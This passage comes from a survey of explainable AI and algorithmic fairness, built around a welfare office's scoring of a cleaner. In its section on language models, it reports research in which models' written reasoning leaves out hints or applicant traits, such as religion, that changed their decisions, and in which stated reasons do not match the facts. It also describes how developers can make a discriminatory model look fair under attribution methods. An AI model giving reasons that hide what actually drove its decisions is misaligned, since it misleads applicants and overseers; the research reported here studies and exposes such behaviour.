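Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, considered how counterfactual explanations could help people understand decisions, contest them and get a different result in future. Finding one is a minimisation problem. If x is the cleaner's application, f is the model and d measures the distance between two applications, the program looks for the altered application x′ that solves:

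minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 50%

If d counts the altered entries, two solutions are equally good. The cleaner would have scored 45 per cent with one employer, or 35 per cent with a matching record. The office could truthfully tell her either that she should have had one job or that its record should have matched her form, but only the second answer would point to the office's own mistake.

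*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that such explanations give decision-makers unchecked power. It also lists easily overlooked assumptions, several of which fail here. One is that the recommended change corresponds to something a person can do, but the cleaner cannot edit the employment record herself. Another is that an input matters only to the decision at hand, but giving up a job would cost her wages. A third is that the model stays the same, but the office might retrain it before she next applies.

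### What she would still not know

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model, typically covering its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. The office's model card could report the model's false positive rates for groups A and B. A datasheet could disclose that employment records take months to update, which might prompt the cleaner to ask about hers. Gyevnar and colleagues think XAI has neglected this kind of transparency about data.

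She could not learn from the attribution or the counterfactual whether her data are right. The mismatch would get 35 points whether the office's record was out of date or she had lied on her form. She also would not learn whether a second job is an acceptable reason for suspicion, because the attribution measures only how the job affects her score. She would not find out how to appeal unless somebody added that information to the letter.

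### When explanation methods disagree

These explanations are useful only if they are faithful, that is, if they accurately reflect what the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still be wrong about the model. Nobody can directly observe how a complex model reaches its decision, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly.

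In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

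The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One model used seven inputs to predict whether the COMPAS tool would rate a defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the input rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods generally disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would resolve such conflicts, in 86 per cent of the answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

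The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may be making different comparisons. The disagreement is still a problem for the cleaner, who would probably receive one explanation without being told that another method might have given a different one.

Another test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. A variant adds them back and measures how quickly it becomes confident again. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used both tests on eight versions of Shapley attribution. The version that set missing inputs to zero did best when inputs were removed, but a version that drew its reference cases from those with a particular prediction did best when they were added back, so the choice of test affects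 which explanation looks most faithful. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, both versions scored poorly for clarity, and none of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate.

### What language models leave out

Large language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer by giving 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints presented the wrong answer as a Stanford professor's view, some as the model's own earlier choice, and some as coming from a stolen answer key.

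Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. It was 79.4 per cent when the hint was a stolen answer key and 35.5 per cent when it was a supposed earlier answer. A different automatic classifier put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent, so these figures depend on the method. Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an applicant who sees only the final answer may not learn that a hint influenced it.

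Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions more like the welfare office's. They had seven language models assess job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. They varied one characteristic of each file at a time, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited that characteristic. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two other models approved 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more applications when the files suggested good English, usually without citing it as a reason.

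The loan and university applications were synthetic. A language model edited them, so some edits may have altered more than the researchers intended. Newer models may also behave differently. But the influences were large enough to affect many people if a bank used such a model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. Any short text leaves something out, so the reasoning may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. They tested this by sampling many answers from three small models. With 16 samples, one model had nearly a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly cautions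 against relying on single runs, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

Incompleteness seems to account for some of the omissions. But an incomplete explanation can be as bad as a false one for a person who wants to challenge a decision. If the letter explaining a decision to an applicant leaves out the influence of her religion, she has no reason to suspect discrimination.

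There is also favourable evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, drawn mostly from data on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers and predicted the second answer in each pair, with and without an explanation of the first. The measure was the share of errors that the explanation removed:

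gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

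These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. If an applicant's religion changes four decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it can still help an observer predict most decisions.

Applicants also need to know whether acting on a stated reason would help. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small language models quiz questions and had them name a fact missing from the description of an option they rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the description already contained the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one group of three models, this shifted the choice towards the rejected option more than an irrelevant sentence did, but a test on three other models did not confirm the effect. If an office used such a model to write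 its letters, an applicant might send in a payslip because the letter said it was missing, when it was already in her file.

### Transparency as an end or a means

Gyevnar and colleagues think XAI would have a problem even if its explanations were faithful. They argue that it treats transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while European law treats it as a means to values such as accountability and human rights. They also distinguish trustworthy systems, which give users good reason to accept outputs as correct, from accountable ones, which let people allocate blame when outputs are wrong. An accurate attribution might help an investigator decide whether to trust the score, but the cleaner needs to know who is responsible for the stale record.

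They were writing in 2023 about a draft of the EU's AI Act, which became law the following year. Their description of XAI also fits some later research less well. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured whether explanations improved analysts' decisions, and Mayne and colleagues measured whether they helped an observer predict a model's behaviour. Both judged explanations by their use, but mainly their use to people who operate or oversee a system. Neither experiment measured whether an explanation helped a decision subject get a mistake reversed, so the criticism still partly applies.

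### When the measures conflict

Datta and colleagues argued in 2022 that the mathematical definitions researchers use as proxies for fairness, privacy and transparency can conflict, so that improving a system on one measure can make it worse on another. The usual proxy for privacy is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes a model's results. Developers often achieve it by adding random noise, which can reduce accuracy most for groups with few records. Datta and colleagues cite a proof that a classifier can satisfy both differential privacy and popular fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equalised odds, only if it is trivial, such as one that gives everyone the same prediction.

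Explanations can also weaken privacy. Attackers can use them to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to build a close copy of the model. Privacy rules can also make unfairness harder to detect. American law generally prohibits lenders from collecting demographic information in credit transactions, and without such data an auditor cannot compare error rates between groups. The welfare office would have the same difficulty if it did not record ethnicity.

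Transparency and fairness conflict when an explanation conceals discrimination. Datta and colleagues report that developers can train a discriminatory model to look fair under common attribution methods. One way is to make the model behave differently on the artificial combinations of inputs that those methods create, such as the 19-year-old with 40 years of contributions. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed such manipulation among the known failures of attribution. Auditors should therefore test the model on real applications as well as read its explanations.

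### How developers and auditors can use partial explanations

Developers and auditors can use an imperfect explanation more safely than an applicant can, because they can check it against other evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

An auditor can also identify what influences a model without relying on its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by varying the files. They found gender and race preferences that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as new ones, such as a preference for formal writing. To check their method, they gave a model 40 secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain characteristics. The method detected 34 and correctly identified whether each favoured or disfavoured the characteristic. It can find only influences that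 a person or another model suggests testing, and people still have to decide which are unfair.

At the welfare office, an auditor could start with the attributions for people whom investigators had cleared. If mismatched employment records accounted for much of their scores, the auditor could compare a sample of the records with payslips. Approximate attributions would be enough, because the payslips would show whether the records were wrong. If they were, the office could correct them and stop using the mismatch to flag people in the meantime.

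## What people say about fair decisions in interviews and open answers

Questionnaires about fairness cover only the concerns their designers thought of. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran into this limit in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* when they adapted a standard justice questionnaire to decisions made by computers. In early tests, people found several questions hard to interpret, especially those about how the decision-maker had treated them, so the researchers dropped those questions. People still brought up dignity when the researchers interviewed them.

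### Judged by other people's records

In interviews, 19 people in a small British city each read 15 invented cases and talked through their reactions. In the cases, a computer refused somebody a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account. Most cases came with an explanation, such as a list of the factors that counted most or a change that would have altered the result.

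Many interviewees objected to judging a person by what others had done. One complained that the statistics were "reducing a human being to a percentage" and left out the man's actual ability. Another said that an earlier employee's poor performance did not mean the next one would do badly, since something else might have affected the first. Some were more comfortable with predictions from a person's own past. One agreed that a bank should turn down an applicant because he had not managed to repay his existing debts.

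Interviewees also complained that decisions were undignified and arbitrary. One said sarcastically that an automatic refusal of promotion would make an employee feel valued, and others objected that there was no chance to negotiate. A woman who called the system "rude" thought its very precise cut-offs must be arbitrary, which seemed mean to her. Interviewees also cared whether the person could have acted differently. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation said how much extra income would have been enough, while another objected that people do not choose their gender or where they are born. A few doubted that fairness applied at all, because they thought a computer only does what somebody tells it to.

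The interviewees' long discussions of the explanations don't show that a different style of explanation would change how fair people think a decision is. When Binns and colleagues tested this online, style made little difference to the ratings of 325 people who each saw cases with a single style of explanation, or with none. Another 65 people, who compared four styles for the same case, gave lower ratings to explanations that described a similar past customer, especially compared with those that named a change that would have helped. The interviewees had also seen several styles, so comparing them may have prompted some of their criticism.

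### Thousands of short answers

Nineteen interviews can reveal a concern and the reasoning behind it, but not how common it is. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, came closer to measuring this by analysing 3,697 written answers from a representative survey panel in Germany. In July 2021, panel members read about a computer program used in banking, hiring, early release from prison or unemployment services. Either the program decided alone or a person had the final say. Respondents rated how fair this was and then explained their rating.

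The researchers drew up 23 codes from the answers. They could interpret 3,404 answers and gave each between one and five codes, for a total of 4,366 code assignments.

| Theme | Share of all codes | Frequent or notable codes (number of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human elements | 43% | Every person is different (745); a human should decide (513); the parties should talk to each other (388) |
| Shortcomings of the data | 25% | Data capture too little of a life (600); data may be false (252) or out of date (225) |
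| Social impact | 16% | Privacy (222); the purpose of the tool (149); unequal access to resources (134) |
| Properties of AI | 16% | Useful if a human stays in control (404); objective (169); not transparent (25) |

Four codes came up mainly in answers that rated the decision as fair: usefulness as an aid, objectivity, a worthwhile purpose and reward for merit. The other 19 appeared mostly with unfavourable ratings.

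Only 11 answers mentioned that training data can carry past discrimination into new decisions, although much of the research on fairness metrics is about this problem. But half the answers had 12 words or fewer, and nobody asked respondents what else worried them. The counts therefore show what came to mind first, which may not be what people would care about most after some thought. The descriptions also influenced the answers, as people mentioned false data and privacy more often when the program described to them used information from the internet.

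Discrimination was prominent in the answers to a differently worded question. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 150 law students and young lawyers to define algorithmic fairness. They mentioned the absence of bias or discrimination in 51 answers, the quality of the decision in 50, the use of relevant factors in 34 and transparency in only four. Their legal training may explain part of the difference from the German answers. However, they had just read about a loan system that used race and gender and an airline system that used age and gender, which probably made discrimination easier to think of. None of the scenarios they judged was set in a court.

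People's demands can also conflict. Many of the German respondents wanted officials to consider each person separately, while others praised computers for applying the same rules to everybody. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found the same tension in open answers about loan decisions, and another between involving a human and deciding quickly. An authority can partly reconcile individual consideration with uniform rules. The welfare office, for example, could apply one rule to all applications and still ask each flagged applicant about her circumstances before stopping a payment. That would take staff time and make it harder to decide quickly.

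### People with something at stake

Most of these participants judged invented cases about other people. In a 2022 survey that Szafran and Bach summarise, Van Nuenen and colleagues instead asked 663 people from disadvantaged or marginalised groups about automated systems that had treated them unfairly. Respondents described more than 20 types of unfair treatment. Prominent examples were losing access to resources such as jobs and having a system force them into a category that did not fit. They also often complained that the systems were opaque, a problem the German respondents and the young lawyers rarely mentioned. This may be because people notice a missing explanation mainly when they need one.

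For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, and put them in a position much like the cleaner's. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and mentioned that staff used an AI system. The letter included a phone number for objections.

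Besides a way to appeal, the interviewees wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision, and to know who was responsible for it. They also wanted support from the authority and from other people in the same position. Their requests for information are unsurprising, because the researchers wanted to learn what information people need to contest a decision. Their wish for support from other recipients is more informative, because an individual letter with a phone number does not offer it. The letter was not real, so the study cannot show how many of them would have phoned the city.

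In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked people about an algorithm that had helped an American county allocate scarce housing for more than two years. It predicts how likely homeless applicants are to make more than four emergency room visits, have a publicly funded psychiatric hospital stay or go to jail over the next year if they remain homeless. Applicants with a higher predicted risk get a higher score, from 1 to 10, which determines the waiting list they join.

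The researchers used comic strips to explain eight parts of the system's design, including the choice of problem, the data and the model. Each strip had a blank panel for participants' ideas, followed by a panel showing what the county did. People who were or had been homeless, county staff and service providers criticised the system's objective as well as its model, data and use. This shows that people without technical training can criticise specific design choices once somebody explains them. An audit of error rates would not have revealed their doubts about the objective, because it takes the prediction target as given.

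*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) describes workshops in which families affected by child welfare decisions raised similar doubts. Along with child welfare workers and service providers, they objected that the systems focused on people's deficits, and they questioned whether the data were biased.

Researchers can avoid steering people by studying what they write unprompted. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) drew on posts in r/jobs, a large online forum where job seekers complained about biased interactions, imbalances of power and employers who misread their qualifications. Many of these complaints could apply equally to human recruiters. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), 14 participants worried more about recruiters' biases than about those of AI systems. They had just used a tool the researchers built to explain hiring decisions and give guidance,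 so they might have judged software that simply rejected them more harshly.

### Turning an idea of fairness into a test

An auditor must decide how to measure "treat me as an individual" before calculating whether a system does it. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training made such decisions themselves. The researchers showed participants a simple model that uses 20 features of a borrower to predict good or bad credit, and asked what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight existing metrics as examples and helped each participant turn their ideas into measurable criteria with an interactive prototype. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes.

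Participants usually began with the list of features. Nine thought that some features should be left out of the model, and eight would allow certain features if they had little or no influence. Many also chose which groups to protect. One participant, who reported having been turned down before for being an immigrant, worried about bias based on nationality or race. Another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset typically protect only the young.

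The 18 participants produced 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers are as likely as others to get a good prediction |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Changing a person's gender never changes the prediction, and equal shares of men and women get a good one |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers are as likely as others to get a good prediction |
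| A procedural rule | 18 | 12 | The developers leave gender, foreign worker status and telephone out of the training data |

Even when participants used an existing metric, they often applied it to unusual groups. Only 2 of those 15 criteria concerned age or gender, and the rest used features that the law does not protect, such as type of job. All the combined criteria joined metrics with "and", so a model had to meet every one.

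Three of the six new outcome metrics were the false negative rate, here the share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly predicts to have bad credit. Luo and colleagues call this standard statistic new only because it was not among the eight metrics they had explained. Participants applied it to everyone at once instead of comparing groups, so it comes close to capturing the cleaner's non-comparative complaint.

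Of the 18 procedural rules, 10 excluded features from training and 8 specified which features should count and by how much. One participant required credit history and savings to have some weight, gender and age to have none, and credit history to outweigh everything else. In a model of this kind, giving gender no weight produces the same predictions as leaving it out, and under either rule other features can still act as proxies for gender.

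Most participants tolerated a deviation of no more than 20 per cent from the ideal result. Of the 13 who prioritised their criteria, eight specified how many the model had to pass, and two of these eight required it to pass all. Given the impossibility theorems, a rule that lets a model fail one or two criteria may be more practical.

The prototype did not support everything that participants wanted. It had no option for excluding features or for criteria based on accuracy, so the researchers programmed unsupported criteria by hand during the sessions. It also did not cover causal reasoning, which is needed to ask whether discrimination had lowered a borrower's savings. Its procedural options covered the model's use of features and whether everybody went through the same process, but not a hearing or a chance to correct false data.

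No participant's procedural rule required these either, but this is weak evidence that participants thought them unimportant, because they were working from a list of features and had to produce something measurable. In the German survey, where people could write whatever they liked, people called for personal contact in 388 answers.

### Concerns that have no metric

The recurring concerns in these studies cover all four dimensions of perceived fairness, but researchers have established metrics mainly for distributive fairness.

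| Dimension | What people object to | What researchers can already measure | What has no established metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Unequal chances; refusals for creditworthy people; penalties for things nobody chose | Differences between groups; error rates | Whether this person deserved the result |
| Procedural | Irrelevant, false or old data; no chance to speak | Which features a model uses, and their weights | Whether anybody listened and was willing to reconsider |
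| Interpersonal | Reducing a person to a number; lack of empathy | Ratings of respect in questionnaires | Whether the treatment was in fact respectful |
| Informational | Reasoning nobody can follow; no advice on what to do next | Whether an explanation matches the model | Whether the reasons are adequate for the person who receives them |

Privacy, surveillance and the purpose of a system don't fit neatly into any row. They concern whether an authority should use the system at all, as does the cleaner's objection to scoring people who ask for help.

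Some of the gaps may be harder to narrow than they look. The welfare office could, for example, count how many flagged applicants spoke to a member of staff before their payments stopped. But if staff had to meet a target for these conversations, they could ring every applicant, read out a script and stop the payment anyway.

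## Experiments on which rules and metrics people judge fair

In an experiment, researchers offer everybody the same few rules or statistics and count which ones people judge fairest, whereas interviewees can raise whatever bothers them. Researchers have reported support for demographic parity, for equal false positive rates, for accuracy at the expense of equality, and for leaving a gap between groups alone, so the welfare office can't rely on such counts alone to decide which figures to equalise between groups A and B. Some of these results conflict, while others differ because participants answered different questions.

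### Loans, crime and bail

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the fairness of three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants: giving it all to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to their repayment rates. The workers knew only each applicant's loan repayment rate. With rates of 70 and 40 per cent, the proportional rule gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

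Each worker saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. Workers rated the proportional division fairer than the equal one for every pair. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better repayer when the rates were 55 and 50 per cent or 70 and 40 per cent, but the difference was not significant for the other two pairs, which had much wider gaps.

The researchers call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", which is easy to confuse with calibration within groups. The rule divides money between two people whose repayment rates are known, so it involves no mistaken predictions, and support for it is not evidence for either side in the COMPAS dispute. The proportional rule may have appealed to participants because it is a compromise between the other two options.

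A second experiment, with 1,800 other workers, made one applicant Black and the other white. Participants again rated the proportional division fairest overall, but race affected how they judged the alternatives. When the applicants' repayment rates were 70 and 40 per cent, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for the principle of affirmative action.

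Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested group metrics without asking participants to name one. Participants saw the race and gender of ten people, whether each had actually reoffended (or had skin cancer), and what two algorithms had predicted for each person. They then said which algorithm was more discriminatory.

The researchers inferred each person's metric from a series of such choices. Suppose one algorithm flags as many Black defendants as white ones but makes all its mistakes about Black defendants, while the other spreads its mistakes evenly but flags mostly Black defendants. Somebody who objects to the first probably cares about equal accuracy, and somebody who objects to the second probably cares about demographic parity. With comparisons picked at random, the researchers would have needed at least 600 per person.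 Instead, a program used a person's earlier answers to pick the next comparison, and needed at most 20. It started by giving four metrics a probability of one quarter each, then updated them by Bayes' rule:

P(metric | answers) = P(answers | metric) × P(metric) / P(answers)

The researchers allowed for some inconsistent answers and matched a participant to a metric once that metric's probability passed 80 per cent. Demographic parity matched 80 of 100 participants in the crime scenario and 73 of 100 in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than four participants.

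In every comparison, the two algorithms made the same number of mistakes overall. This kept views about accuracy from influencing the answers, but it also meant that nobody had to decide whether demographic parity was worth extra mistakes, a decision an office faces when base rates differ. The four metrics did not include equal false positive rates, ProPublica's main concern. The researchers included them in another version that left out demographic parity, but could not confidently match most participants to any metric.

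Demographic parity is also the easiest of the metrics to check by eye, because a participant only has to count the flags in each group and can ignore who really reoffended. To see whether this mattered, Srivastava and colleagues gave another 20 people in each scenario the gaps on all four metrics, already calculated. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. Participants in the cancer scenario had been told that people with a certain skin tone might be at higher risk. If so, an algorithm with demographic parity would have to miss cases in one group or raise false alarms in another. Not having to count may have changed some people's choices.

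Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, got a different answer from 502 Mechanical Turk workers. Each compared bar charts for two models that a city might use to grant bail. One pair looked like this:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants wrongly denied bail (false positive rate) | 35% in both groups | 45% in one group, 24% in the other |
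| Correct predictions (accuracy) | 79% in one group, 53% in the other | 61% in both groups |

A slim majority of participants preferred the model with equal false positive rates, with 53.7 per cent choosing it when the unequal figures disadvantaged white defendants and 56.8 per cent when they disadvantaged Black defendants. Fewer than one in five preferred equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. However, the model with equal false positive rates was also more accurate on a simple average of the two groups (66 per cent, against 61), and some people may have chosen it for that reason.

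Another comparison was between equal false positive rates and demographic parity, meaning equal shares of each group receiving bail. When the inequality disadvantaged white defendants, 47.4 per cent preferred equal false positive rates and 15.8 per cent preferred equal shares. When it disadvantaged Black defendants, neither option was significantly more popular. This comparison conflicts most clearly with Srivastava and colleagues' result.

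### Which inputs a model may use

People also judge a model by the information it uses. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) examines this for predictions of criminal risk. According to Harrison and colleagues, people's judgements depended on whether an input seemed relevant and reliable, and whether the person being assessed had any choice about it. The cleaner's out-of-date employment record would fail on reliability.

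These judgements can change with the consequences. In related work by Grgić-Hlača's group, about a fifth of people thought it fair to consider race, but 42 per cent did if it made predictions more accurate. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers point out in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* that forbidding an algorithm to consider race or gender can lead to worse outcomes. In Broward County, for example, leaving out sex made women look riskier than they were. People who reject an input in a survey may not have considered these effects.

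People may also want different metrics for different inputs, which an experiment designed to find each person's single favourite metric would miss. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could pair features of a borrower with any of eight metrics or with a rule of their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own rules 28 times and equal true positive rates 20 times. One participant used a different metric for each of credit history, foreign worker status and gender, and a custom rule for the purpose of the loan.

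### When the groups already differ

Srivastava and colleagues' participants could see whether predictions were right, but were not told why an algorithm did better for one group. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of background information affects people's judgements, focusing on infra-marginality, where groups have different error rates because their risks differ.

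Participants read about a hospital's cancer prediction system and two groups called Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7.

| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
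| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Existing gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the two separate models were equally accurate, participants rated both equal systems fairer than an unequal one. When they knew nothing about the separate models, they rated equality at the higher level fairest. But when they saw a ten-percentage-point gap between those models, the system that preserved it had the highest average rating, significantly above equality at the average level. Its lead over equality at the higher level was weaker, reaching significance only at the lenient 10 per cent level in three of four comparisons.

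Fairness ratings also depended on how much training data each group had. When the group with lower accuracy had less data, the hospital could perhaps close the gap by collecting more, and participants' ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that group had more data, a shortage could not explain the gap, and in three of four such comparisons participants rated preserving the gap significantly fairer than the alternative. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a gap more readily when they think it reflects a harder task.

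That explanation seems plausible, but there are others. Equality at the higher level would have helped Race B without hurting Race A, so it is odd that participants judged it less fair. Some participants may have doubted that a joint model could do so much better for Race B than a model built for that group. The researchers also suggest that participants took the original accuracies as a reference point. Finally, the study presented infra-marginality only indirectly, through accuracy, and never showed participants how common cancer was in each group.

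The sample was unusual as well. The researchers recruited mainly through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of 380 people who began the survey, 85 finished it and passed the checks for attention and consistency, and 52 of these rated their knowledge of machine learning above the scale's midpoint. Such people are probably more familiar than most welfare applicants with the idea that some groups are harder to predict.

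### What people give up for equality

In Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment, demographic parity does not reduce overall accuracy. In a separate survey, they asked people to choose among three algorithms with different trade-offs between accuracy and equality.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

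People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer rather than flu symptoms, and when it affected jail time rather than the amount of bail. Somebody who cares mainly about women should also reject the third algorithm, because it is worse for women than the first.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave some of the 777 people they surveyed in the United States a starker choice. Each read about a system used for mortgages, health insurance, hiring or prison sentences. They chose from options ranging from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour brunettes but gave highly incorrect results. Between 68 per cent (hiring) and 80 per cent (prison sentences) chose one of the two options nearer to accuracy.

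These people still cared about fairness. Many thought inaccuracy was itself unfair, and one wrote that incorrect results were "unfair all around". Some thought that favouring a small group did little harm if everyone else got the right result. They might have answered differently if the system had penalised a racial minority, since brunettes have no comparable history of mistreatment or privilege.

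The same people's answers also depended on what they had to give up for fairness. In the hiring scenario, 76 per cent of those who weighed bias against a privacy risk preferred to limit the bias. The risk was that an employee could find out whether the training data included a particular person's criminal record, and some participants thought employers should know about criminal records anyway. In the mortgage scenario, where the sensitive information was membership of a minority, 60 per cent preferred to protect privacy.

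### Asking about benefit and desert first

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether moral guidance changes the metric people choose. In March 2024, 109 science and engineering students in a Zurich laboratory read about an American employment agency that gives job coaching to everyone its model predicts will find work afterwards. They saw tables of right and wrong predictions for Black and white job seekers, and answered questions that checked whether they understood the two kinds of error.

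In the baseline condition, 54 students chose directly between four metrics. The other 55 answered two questions that together determined their metric. The first asked who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get it and then find work, or everyone the model classifies correctly. The second asked whether to compare average benefits across all job seekers or only those who could find work after coaching. The researchers offered cost as a reason to think job seekers who could find work after coaching were more deserving.

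These are the choices, with counts derived from the paper's results:

| Metric, compared between white and Black job seekers | Baseline (54 students) | With guidance (55 students) | Pairs of answers leading to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Share who get coaching (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Share who get coaching, among those who could find work (equality of opportunity) | 17 | 31 | 3 of 6 |
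| Share of all job seekers who get coaching and find work | 4 | 10 | 1 of 6 |

The guidance clearly changed the choices. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the increase in the last row and report a z-score of 3.28 for it. But a rise from 4 of 54 to 10 of 55 gives a z-score of only about 1.7, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The shift towards equality of opportunity is larger, but part of it may come from the experiment's design. Half the possible pairs of answers led to that metric, so students answering at random would have reached it about half the time. In the experiment, 31 of 55 did. The experiment shows that guidance can steer people to a metric, but not that they reached a more considered view.

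The paper also makes a mistake about equality of opportunity. It defines this metric as the true positive rate, but the figures it gives, 78 per cent for white job seekers and 69 per cent for Black ones, are the model's precision. Of every 100 white job seekers, 88 got coaching and 69 of them found work, and 69 divided by 88 is 78 per cent. For Black job seekers, the same calculation is 46 divided by 67, which is 69 per cent.

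The true positive rate can be calculated from the accuracy figures. The model was right about 77 of every 100 white job seekers. Since 69 of these were true positives, 8 were true negatives. In all, 12 people got no coaching, including these 8, so the other 4 could have found work with it. The true positive rate is 69 / (69 + 4), or about 95 per cent. The same calculation for Black job seekers gives 46 / (46 + 7), or about 87 per cent. The gap between the groups is 8 points instead of 9, so the mistake makes little difference to how unequal the allocation looks. But precision and the true positive rate measure different things, and anyone reusing the figures would misjudge how many suitable people the agency turned away.

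After choosing a metric, the students calculated the gap it produced and rated the allocation. The average rating was 4.2 among those who chose accuracy, which produced a gap of 5 points, and 2.5 among those who chose the metric in the last row, which produced a gap of 23 points. The researchers conclude that the size of the gap influenced the ratings and the metric itself did not. This is hard to establish because each metric always came with the same gap. The result shows how an organisation could make the same allocation look fairer by choosing which statistic to present.

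### Making up for past injustice

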